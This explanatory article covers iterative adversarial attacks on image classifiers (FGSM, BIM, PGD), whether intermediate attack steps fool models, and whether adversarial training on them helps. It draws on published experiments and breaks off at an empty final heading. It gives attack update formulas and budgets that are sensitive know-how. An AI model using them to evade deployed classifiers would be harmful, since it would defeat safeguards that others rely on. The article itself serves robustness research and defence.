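# Intermediate steps of adversarial attacks: whether they fool models and whether training on them helps

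## How iterative attacks and adversarial training work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this as an evasion attack, an attack on what a trained model does with its inputs, and describes versions of it for audio, video, text and malware detection as well as images.

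The alteration has to point in the right direction, because random noise mostly fails. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy inputs, even when the noise is much larger. So attackers compute the direction from the model itself, and the stronger attacks recompute it many times, changing the input a little at each step. Every step produces a new version of the input, called an *iterate*. The last one is the *final iterate*, and the earlier ones are *intermediate iterates*. People who test models or train them to resist attacks normally keep only the final iterate. Many of the discarded ones already fool the model, so a defender might consider training on them.

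### The attacks

A model with parameters $\theta$ takes a clean input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) whose correct label is $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model gives $y$ less probability. Ordinary training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss and try to change the predicted label. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. Research on small colour images commonly uses ε = 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

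Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

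If the loss were a linear function of the input, FGSM would be the best possible attack. A change $\delta$ raises a linear loss by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient's $i$-th entry, and with every $|\delta_i|$ capped at ε, this sum is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The largest sum also grows with the number of inputs, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$ although no single input moves by more than ε. FGSM also works on real networks, and with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, one undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples made from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

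Real losses curve, though, and a gradient computed at $x$ goes stale as the input moves away from $x$. Kurakin and colleagues therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the iterate after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the projection onto the budget: it replaces any point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside. With a cap on each value separately, projection is just clipping. A value above $x + \varepsilon$ becomes $x + \varepsilon$, a value below $x - \varepsilon$ becomes $x - \varepsilon$, and nothing may leave the valid range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and ran ten steps for a budget of 8, enough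 to reach the edge of the region. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at moderate budgets and did less visible damage to the picture.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update from a different starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad \text{each entry of } u \text{ drawn uniformly from } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

Authors use the two names loosely. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who made PGD the standard, treat BIM as essentially PGD already, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, allow either start under the name PGD. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, describe PGD as BIM with a random start. That last usage is the handy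 one for studying intermediate iterates, because the start changes what an intermediate iterate is. (A reader who looks up the formula in Mądry and colleagues will find $x$ inside the gradient where $x_t$ belongs; the attack takes the gradient at the current iterate.)

### One pixel through four steps

If a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 (ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 in the usual notation), the value can range from 92 to 108. If the gradient at this pixel is positive at every step, the attack always pushes the value upward.

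| After step | BIM, from the clean value | PGD, random start at 105 | PGD, random start at 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 105 | 93 |
| 1 | 102 | 107 | 95 |
| 2 | 104 | 108 (clipped from 109) | 97 |
| 3 | 106 | 108 | 99 |
| 4 | 108 | 108 | 101 |

Starting from the clean input, the perturbation grows by 2/255 at each step and reaches the edge of the budget on the last step, so clipping to the budget never changes it. Each intermediate iterate is therefore a smaller perturbation, identical to the result of a shorter attack with a smaller budget. The iterate after one step is an FGSM example with a budget of 2/255, and the iterate after two steps is exactly what a two-step BIM attack with a budget of 4/255 would produce.

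The random starts behave differently. The pixel that started at 105 reaches the maximum allowed change by step two and stays there. The pixel that started at 93 moves back toward its original value of 100 and ends the attack closer to it than it started.

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels). PGD starts by adding a random offset between −8 and 8 to each value, and the largest of these is virtually certain to exceed 7.9 in size. Because the budget limits the largest change to any value, PGD has used nearly all of it before computing a single gradient. The average change per value starts further below the limit. If each value's gradient keeps its sign throughout, the average goes from 4.0 at the start to 4.1, 4.5, 5.1 and 6.0 over the first four steps under PGD, and from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8 under BIM. In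 its early steps, PGD mostly turns harmless noise into a harmful pattern of about the same size. Its intermediate perturbations are less well aimed than the final one but hardly smaller.

Success at an intermediate step therefore means different things for BIM and PGD. If a BIM iterate from halfway through this attack fools a model, the model is weak at half the budget. A PGD iterate from the same point may already use close to the full budget, so its success shows that the attack works quickly but gives little information about smaller budgets. This difference shrinks when BIM runs for longer. With ten steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit at step four, and the later intermediate perturbations are then about as large as the final one.

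Four steps of 2 levels each also cannot move a pixel across an allowed range 16 levels wide, which is presumably partly why attackers who start at a random point take more steps. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of this size and used twenty for their hardest test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for robustness testing, defaults to the same budget and step size, with 100 iterations.

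### Training on the final iterate

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

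The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ within the budget that most increases the current model's loss, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The outer part searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training uses the final iterate of an attack in place of the worst case. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that an attacker relying on gradients will rarely do much better. Danskin's theorem also supports using the final iterate, because it guarantees that the gradient of the loss at a true inner maximum is a usable direction for improving the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues concede that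 the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The theorem gives weaker support for training on an intermediate iterate, which is usually further from the maximum.

*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the procedure line by line. For each training input, $\delta$ starts at zero or at a random value. The attack then takes $K$ steps, each of which adds $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient to $\delta$ and clips the result to ±ε. Training then updates the weights once, using the final $x + \delta$. This is *final-step training*, in which the intermediate iterates are used only to compute the final one, not to update the weights.

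The resulting model's *clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and this figure depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. AutoAttack, a later and stronger standard test, is a fixed set of four complementary attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as the minimal test for any new defence. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains. The robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares at ε = 8/255 have 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

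Training for robustness also takes a lot of computation. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, and the weight update needs one more such pair. $K$-step final-step training thus takes $K + 1$ forward-backward passes per weight update, where ordinary training takes one. Shafahi and colleagues report measured times of 5,418 minutes for seven-step training on CIFAR-10 and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio just under seven, which is close to the eight predicted by counting passes. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out that each attack step requires the perturbation from the step before. The steps therefore have to run in order, even with more hardware. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the computation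 needed to generate multi-step examples a major limitation of the method.

Discarding the intermediate iterates seems to waste computation. A seven-step attack produces six of them for each input and runs a forward and a backward pass on each to take the next step. In *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) asked whether training could benefit from these iterates. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) complained of intermediate examples "sitting idle and waiting for the final versions". Shafahi and colleagues had meanwhile built a training method that computes the gradients for both the attack and the weight update in a single backward pass.

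### Two questions

Whether intermediate iterates fool a fixed model and whether training on them produces a better one are separate questions. After measuring the first, Liu and colleagues say that the iterates reveal the classifier's blind spots and hence can help to build good defences. That natural inference does not follow from the measurement alone, though they did go on to run training experiments.

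To test whether intermediate examples fool a model, a researcher freezes $\theta$, runs the attack and counts wrong labels. In adversarial training, $\theta$ changes after every update, so the next batch of examples comes from a different model. That model may have learned to resist only the perturbations it has seen. The best-documented case is training on FGSM examples. These resemble intermediate iterates in that they take little compute to make and are weaker than a final PGD iterate, though they are not iterates of a longer attack at the same budget. They fool undefended models very reliably. Training on them also appears to work if FGSM is the test. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

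Wong and colleagues then tested such training against a much stronger attack, fifty steps of PGD with ten random restarts. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained on FGSM examples that started from the clean image, had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. They called this kind of failure *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a model resists FGSM but loses nearly all its robustness to iterative attacks. Starting the single step from a random point raised robust accuracy to 44.01%, and seven-step PGD training in the same accelerated setup reached 50.69%. Counting the inputs that fool a frozen model probably would not have predicted that changing the starting point would make a 44-point difference.

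A model can learn to classify correctly everything within 4/255 of its training images and still fail at 8/255, so training on BIM iterates that use half the budget may teach it to withstand only half the budget. PGD iterates mostly avoid this problem because they are nearly full-sized from the start, but they approximate the inner maximum less closely than the final iterate does.

Training on intermediate iterates may still help. Weaker examples might reduce clean accuracy less, and a defender could reasonably accept a point or two less robustness for that benefit. A scheme that updates the weights at every attack step also makes more updates from the same data, so any gain could come from the extra updates rather than the iterates. Only a training experiment can separate these possibilities. It has to report both clean and robust accuracy, test with an attack stronger than the one used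 in training, and give the competing methods the same number of forward-backward passes.

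## How early in an attack the model is fooled

In 2019 Liu and colleagues attacked fixed models and measured their accuracy after every step, and in 2020 they repeated this with longer attacks and more data. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Durgule recorded the step at which each image first fooled the model. All three studies used small images, and in all three, undefended models failed well before the last step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, most of the accuracy loss in adversarially trained models also came early.

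When an attack succeeds early, a fraction of the budget may be enough to fool the model, or the attack may need only a few gradients to find a damaging direction. The three studies differ in how well their results distinguish between these explanations.

### Ten steps of BIM

For the 2019 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. In each group, they trained one classifier on clean images only and the other three on clean images mixed with adversarial examples from FGSM, ten-step BIM and thirty-step BIM respectively. They then attacked every classifier with ten steps of BIM and measured its accuracy after each step. Each step used a tenth of the budget, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

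Accuracy fell steadily on all of them. By about step 8, the clean-trained and FGSM-trained classifiers were below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. FGSM training gave no real protection against BIM. On MNIST, the FGSM-trained classifier got 98.65% of FGSM examples right but only 2.16% of ten-step BIM examples. The BIM-trained classifiers stayed much more accurate, but most of their accuracy loss still came within about six steps.

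That loss was small on MNIST. The accuracy of the classifier trained on ten-step BIM examples fell 5.7 points, from 98.97% on clean images to 93.29% after all ten steps, so "most of the loss" could be as little as three points. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of the same kind of classifier fell 21 points, from 88.59% to 67.45%. Liu and colleagues conclude that intermediate iterates reveal the majority of a classifier's blind spots. This is fair for the blind spots that BIM can find, but BIM finds one for only about one MNIST image in eighteen.

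### A smaller budget is often enough

By step 6, the perturbation in these attacks could be at most 0.18 on MNIST and 0.12 on Fashion-MNIST. Perturbation size and step number increase together, so the accuracy curve cannot show which of them lowers accuracy.

Croce and Hein (2019) ran a long attack at several fixed budgets in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, so their results can serve as a check. The accuracies below are for PGD with 150 steps and 100 random restarts on the first 1,000 test images.

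| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under long PGD attacks, by budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 98.7% | 74.6% at 0.05; 40.4% at 0.07; 12.8% at 0.09; 2.4% at 0.11 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.5% | 93.7% at 0.2; 91.4% at 0.25; 87.6% at 0.3; 13.8% at 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 89.2% | 55.6% at 1/255; 22.9% at 2/255; 8.6% at 3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 79.4% | 65.5% at 2/255; 49.0% at 4/255; 36.6% at 6/255; 29.6% at 8/255 |

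The undefended MNIST network is almost useless at a perturbation budget of 0.11. The BIM attack of Liu and colleagues can exceed 0.11 on its fourth step, and by step 8 it can have changed every pixel by more than twice that amount. They used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the size of the perturbation is enough to explain why an undefended model fails by step 8.

Most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's loss in accuracy also comes early. It loses 30 points at 4/255 and about 50 at 8/255. A smaller share of the loss comes early for the adversarially trained MNIST model, which loses 4.8 points at 0.2 and 10.9 at the full budget of 0.3, then collapses just beyond that.

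### Thirty steps and the ratio ρ

In 2020 Liu and colleagues ran BIM for thirty steps and added CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The step size was a tenth of the budget on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a seventh on CIFAR-10, so the attack could reach the full budget by step 10 or step 7. The remaining steps changed the perturbation but could not make it larger. This experiment is better than the ten-step one because perturbation size stops rising with step number partway through.

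(The update formula printed in the paper clips each step separately, which would let the perturbation grow to three times the budget or more. The text treats the budget as a limit on the whole perturbation, and the results fit that reading.)

The researchers reported a ratio of error rates in place of accuracy:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{error rate after step } t}{\text{error rate after step } 30}$$

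A value of 1 means that the model already makes as many mistakes as it will at the end of the attack. For undefended models, ρ levelled off after about five steps. For BIM-trained models, it rose steeply to about 0.8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, then increased slowly. The slowdown began at step 10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and at step 7 on CIFAR-10, which is when the attack can first reach the edge of the budget.

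Liu and colleagues noticed the coincidence and used it when designing a training method based on these measurements. They also concluded that a large portion of intermediate iterates are good adversarial examples, which is true of this attack, but largely because of how they set it up. Of the 29 intermediate iterates, 20 come at or after the bend on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 23 on CIFAR-10. The perturbations in these iterates can be as large as in the final one. The researchers themselves say that iterates before the bend fool BIM-trained models much less often.

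There is also a problem with ρ itself. An error rate includes the images that the model gets wrong with no attack at all, so ρ does not start at zero. Before the first step it equals

$$\rho_0 = \frac{1 - \text{clean accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy after the full attack}}$$

The paper's test accuracies give a rough idea of how much this matters. The BIM-trained MNIST model has 99.01% clean accuracy and 93.83% under BIM, so $\rho_0 \approx 0.99 / 6.17 \approx 0.16$. Subtracting the clean errors from the numerator and denominator of the ratio counts only the errors that the attack causes, and gives $(\rho_t - \rho_0)/(1 - \rho_0)$.

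| BIM-trained model | Clean error | Error under BIM | ρ before any attack | ρ at the bend | Share of added errors present at the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99% | 6.17% | 0.16 | about 0.8 | about 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.81% | 30.29% | 0.46 | about 0.8 | about 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.17% | 53.23% | 0.36 | about 0.9 | about 0.84 |

These figures are approximate because the attacks in the accuracy table differ from the one used to compute ρ. The table's attacks ran for 40 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they ran for 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget in size. For undefended models, the starting value is only about 0.01 to 0.09, so the correction hardly changes their curves.

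The correction makes a large difference on Fashion-MNIST. Nearly half of the final errors were there before the attack began. Of the errors that the attack added, more than a third came after the bend, when the attack had no budget left.

### Fewer and larger steps

Both papers also test step size separately. Liu and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and divided it into $N$ equal steps, so $N = 1$ is FGSM and a larger $N$ gives a finer attack. In the 2019 test, the accuracy of the clean-trained and FGSM-trained classifiers fell below 10% once $N$ exceeded 4. The accuracy of the BIM-trained classifiers stopped falling at about $N = 5$ on MNIST and $N = 10$ on Fashion-MNIST. In the 2020 test, which used values of $N$ up to 30 on three datasets, ρ levelled off at around $N = 5$ for both undefended and BIM-trained models.

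This test separates the effect of perturbation size from that of the number of gradients. Five steps that cover the whole budget push an undefended classifier's accuracy below chance, but it takes about eight steps when each is a tenth of the budget. With the same number of gradients, the larger perturbation lowers accuracy more.

It would be easy to conclude that an attack gains nothing after five or ten steps, but the two 2020 experiments together show otherwise. Write $E(n, T)$ for the error rate after $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/n$. On the BIM-trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models, the step-size test gives $E(10,10) \approx E(30,30)$, because ρ has levelled off by $N = 10$. The thirty-step test gives $E(10,10) \approx 0.8\,E(10,30)$, because step 10 of that attack is the same thing as a ten-step attack. So

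$$E(10,30) \approx 1.25\,E(30,30)$$

An attack that takes thirty steps of a tenth of the budget causes about a quarter more errors than one that takes thirty steps of a thirtieth, although both compute thirty gradients. The likely reason is that the smaller steps only just add up to the full budget. If the gradient at a pixel changes sign even once, that pixel ends up short of the limit, and the attack has no steps left to correct it. Liu and colleagues thus found that dividing the same total movement into smaller steps hardly helps, while allowing more total movement does.

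In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein also found that the loss under fixed-step PGD flattens after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps do not produce a better attack in the end. They warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations. PGD also flattens below the true maximum loss. Their own variant, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, reached a higher loss on every model in their detailed comparison. The difference in robust accuracy was small across their wider set of models, averaging 54.00% under their variant and 54.84% under the best fixed-step version on the usual loss.

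Accuracy under PGD can also level off at a value that doesn't reflect the model's robustness. In their 2019 paper, Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network proposed as a defence, and ordinary PGD left it with 90.2% accuracy at 8/255, whether the steps were a tenth or half of the budget. They then divided the network's outputs by a million, which does not change any prediction. Accuracy under PGD dropped to 12.9% with steps of a tenth of the budget and 2.5% with steps of half. The original outputs were so extreme that the gradient had rounded to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. A step-by-step record of the first attack would have shown accuracy barely falling.

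Liu and colleagues infer from the step-size test that adversarial training does not need very small steps. Their 2019 results support this on MNIST, where classifiers trained on ten-step and thirty-step BIM examples came within 0.3 points of each other. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier trained on thirty steps had 70.75% accuracy against thirty-step BIM, compared with 65.96% for the one trained on ten. However, the thirty-step classifier's clean accuracy was two points lower, and each pass through the training data took 142 seconds instead of 56. Liu and colleagues call the benefit of small steps marginal. That seems to slightly understate a five-point gain in robustness, though a defender with limited computing power might well agree.

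### Counting steps to the first failure

Accuracy after each step is an average over many images. Researchers can also record the first step at which the model gets each image wrong, usually called *steps to failure*. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used this number, written κ, to decide how much weight to give each image in training. They reasoned that images the model gets wrong sooner lie closer to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

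For an attack that starts from the clean image with step size α, this reasoning has a simple basis. After κ steps no pixel has moved by more than κα, and the label is now wrong, so the boundary lies somewhere within that distance:

$$d_\infty(x) \le \kappa \alpha$$

Here $d_\infty(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, where size means the largest change to any pixel. Zhang and colleagues treat κα as an approximation of this distance. Strictly, κα is an upper limit, and it will overstate the distance if the attack takes an indirect path.

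Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give an example of how inaccurate the step count can be. On one image, PGD stopped making progress at about step 14 and had still not fooled the model after 50 steps, so the image counted as robust. An attack with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model by step 15. Wang and colleagues also object that the count can take only a few values. In their ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10, most images with a count of 10 were safe, but some vulnerable images had the same count.

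### Durgule's three models

Durgule measured steps to failure on three small Fashion-MNIST networks with two convolutional layers each. He trained one on clean images only and the other two on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each model, he took 3,000 images it classified correctly and ran 20 steps of PGD from one random start, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. He measured robust accuracy separately on all 10,000 test images, using three random starts and counting the worst result for each image.

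| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the clean-trained model's first failures are concentrated at "step 0", Durgule's label for the point just after the first update. First failures are scattered across the attack for the model trained at 0.1 and spike at the last step for the model trained at 0.2. Durgule concludes that the number of steps to failure distinguishes the three models more clearly than any other measurement taken during the attack.

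The random start makes failures after the first update hard to interpret. The noise alone uses nearly the whole budget by the usual measure, so these images were misclassified under a perturbation of nearly full size, even though the update moved each pixel by at most a quarter of the budget. The count also begins after the first update, so it would include any image that the noise alone caused the model to misclassify. Random noise rarely does that, and a run with noise and no gradient steps would show how often it happened here.

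The spike at step 20, the last step of the attack, consists largely of images that never fooled the model. They have no first failure to record, so the chart groups them with any images that first fooled the model at that step. Wang and colleagues describe this ambiguity. A separate bar for these images would avoid it.

The robust accuracies also suggest that the two adversarially trained models differ less on this chart than Durgule's description implies. At a budget of 0.1, the model trained at 0.1 keeps 72.98 of its 86.02 points of accuracy, so about 85% of the images it classifies correctly stay correct even under three attacks. For the model trained at 0.2, about 89% do. If the 3,000 images are typical, both charts should have most of their images at the last step, and they can differ only in the remaining 15% or 11%.

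Durgule's other main finding has a similar mismatch. He reports that the two models have nearly the same average loss throughout the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies differ by almost 60 points. But the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and the 60-point gap comes from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the robust accuracies differ by 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected and do not show that loss curves are misleading.

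Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more informative. He computed the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Early in the attack it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. Later steps therefore largely continue in the direction of earlier ones on the first model, while on the second the attack keeps changing direction before it settles. The second model is slightly more robust at 0.1 and far more robust at 0.2, so robustness doesn't require steady gradients. Durgule acknowledges that he tested only one small architecture on one dataset.

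The study's most useful result for a defender may be that the model trained at a budget of 0.1 kept only 8.35% accuracy against attacks at the full 0.2, while the model trained at 0.2 kept 68.24%. Training at the larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Both models trained on final iterates, so this comparison doesn't test training on intermediate ones, but it shows how little protection may carry over from half the budget to all of it.

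### Larger models

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, counted how many steps PGD took to fool much larger networks. They attacked twelve models from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially robust classifiers, with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes). Each attack started from the clean image and took steps of a quarter of the budget, so we know the size of the perturbation at each step, as we do for BIM.

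| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Mean steps to failure | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 77.48% | 58.15% | 3.61 | 3 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.19% | 59.27% | 3.58 | 3 |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 81.11% | 67.52% | 3.84 | 3 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 48.19% | 2.95 | 3 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 91.73% | 59.05% | 4.52 | 3 |

The means and medians cover only the images on which the attack eventually fooled the model. The median was three steps for eleven of the twelve models and two for the other. An undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet also had a median of three. After three steps the perturbation is at most three-quarters of the budget, so at least half of the successful attacks on every model succeeded before they could have used the full budget. Attacks therefore succeed early on large photographs and modern architectures too, as Liu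 and colleagues found on small images, and a smaller budget would again have been enough for many of the images.

The medians are similar, but the attack succeeds much less often on defended models than on undefended ones. PGD fools an undefended network on nearly every image. By the end of the attack, it fools the defended ConvNeXt-L on only about a quarter of the images that the model classifies correctly. Most of the iterates that a defender collected from step 3 of an attack on such a model would therefore not fool it.

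A few images take many more steps than the rest to fool the model. For one of the CIFAR-100 models, the median is 2 steps, but these slower images raise the mean to 7.96. Doldo and colleagues mention images that need thousands of steps.

Doldo and colleagues also explain why so many of the later steps achieve nothing. With a fixed step size, each iterate depends only on the one before it, so if the attack returns to an earlier iterate, it repeats the same loop forever. On most of the models, this happened within about 100 steps for a typical surviving image, and the attack usually bounced between points on the edge of the budget. Stopping at the first repeat gives the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps, and takes about a tenth of the computation on most of the ImageNet models.

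If an attack enters a loop, it will never fool the model on that image, though a different attack still might. This seems uncommon on ImageNet, where all but one of the robust accuracies were within one percentage point of those from RobustBench's stronger set of attacks. On CIFAR-100, the gap reached seven points.

Doldo and colleagues report averages and medians, and nobody seems to have published accuracy at every step for robust models of this size. The closest results are in a 2019 paper by Croce and Hein, who plotted accuracy against computation for ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. Their own attack usually did well within a few steps, often sooner than PGD, but in some tests further iterations still lowered accuracy significantly.

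## What the shape of the decision boundary explains

Undefended models fail within the first few steps of an attack. A nearby decision boundary is enough to explain this, even if it is perfectly flat. A curved boundary can explain why an input fools the model at one step but not the next, and it is one reason an attack may change direction.

### A flat boundary is enough for early success

Take a classifier with two classes that scores each input by a margin

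$$m(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the gradient of the loss points along $-w$ everywhere. A sign step of size α therefore moves each value $x_i$ by α in the direction $-\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and the margin changes by

$$m(x_{t+1}) - m(x_t) = -\alpha \sum_i |w_i| = -\alpha \|w\|_1.$$

If the clean input has margin $m$, its margin after $t$ steps of BIM within the budget is $m - t\alpha\|w\|_1$. The attack crosses the boundary at the first whole step beyond

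$$\frac{m}{\alpha \|w\|_1}.$$

The distance to the boundary, measured as the largest change to any single value, is $d = m/\|w\|_1$. The number of steps to failure is therefore the smallest whole number greater than $d/\alpha$, and multiplying it by $\alpha$ overstates the distance by at most $\alpha$.

The attack also never crosses back over the decision boundary, because the signs of the gradient are the same at every point. Each value keeps moving in the same direction unless clipping stops it.

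Suppose the boundary is $d = 3/255$ away, the step size is $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Then $d/\alpha = 1.5$, and the attack crosses the boundary at step 2.

| After step | Perturbation | Margin, in units of $\|w\|_1/255$ | Model fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 2/255 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 4/255 | −1 | yes |
| 3 | 6/255 | −3 | yes |
| 4 | 8/255 | −5 | yes |

Two of the three intermediate iterates fool this model, only because the decision boundary lies well inside the budget. Any boundary closer than 6/255 to the clean input would give a success before the last step. Recomputing the gradient did not improve the attack, because FGSM with the full budget reaches the same point as step 4. The intermediate iterates all lie on the straight line from the clean input to the final iterate, so they give a defender weaker versions of one example and no new directions.

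A random start changes the timing slightly. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image carry equal weight, the harmful and helpful parts of the noise nearly cancel. Noise of up to 8/255 per value then typically shifts the margin only as much as a coordinated move of 0.08/255 per value. Over the next four steps of 2/255, the average movement in the harmful direction reaches 1.9/255, 3.5/255, 4.9/255 and 6.0/255. The gains shrink because values that started near the limit in that direction soon reach it. PGD therefore also crosses a boundary 3/255 away at step 2, although its perturbation was almost full-sized from the start. It would miss a boundary 7/255 away, which BIM crosses on its last step.

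The derivation covers two classes. With more classes, the loss gradient is a sum of the directions towards each wrong class, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those classes. These probabilities change during the attack, so the gradient can change direction even if the boundary between every pair of classes is flat. A change of direction is therefore weak evidence of a curved boundary.

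Undefended networks have decision boundaries very close to natural images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) tested a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet. With ordinary training, it had 84.19% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 1/255 under AutoAttack, so changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level was enough to fool it on every image. The adversarially trained version lost 4.7 points of accuracy at 1/255, 9.8 at 2/255 and 21.1 at the full 4/255. So nearly half of the images that an attacker can break with the full budget need only half of it.

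If the undefended boundary were also flat, an attack with steps of 1/255 would fool such a model by its second step at the latest. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with steps of that size, and fooling it took a median of three steps. It is a different network, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a close boundary doesn't guarantee that the first gradient points towards it.

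### What a curved boundary adds

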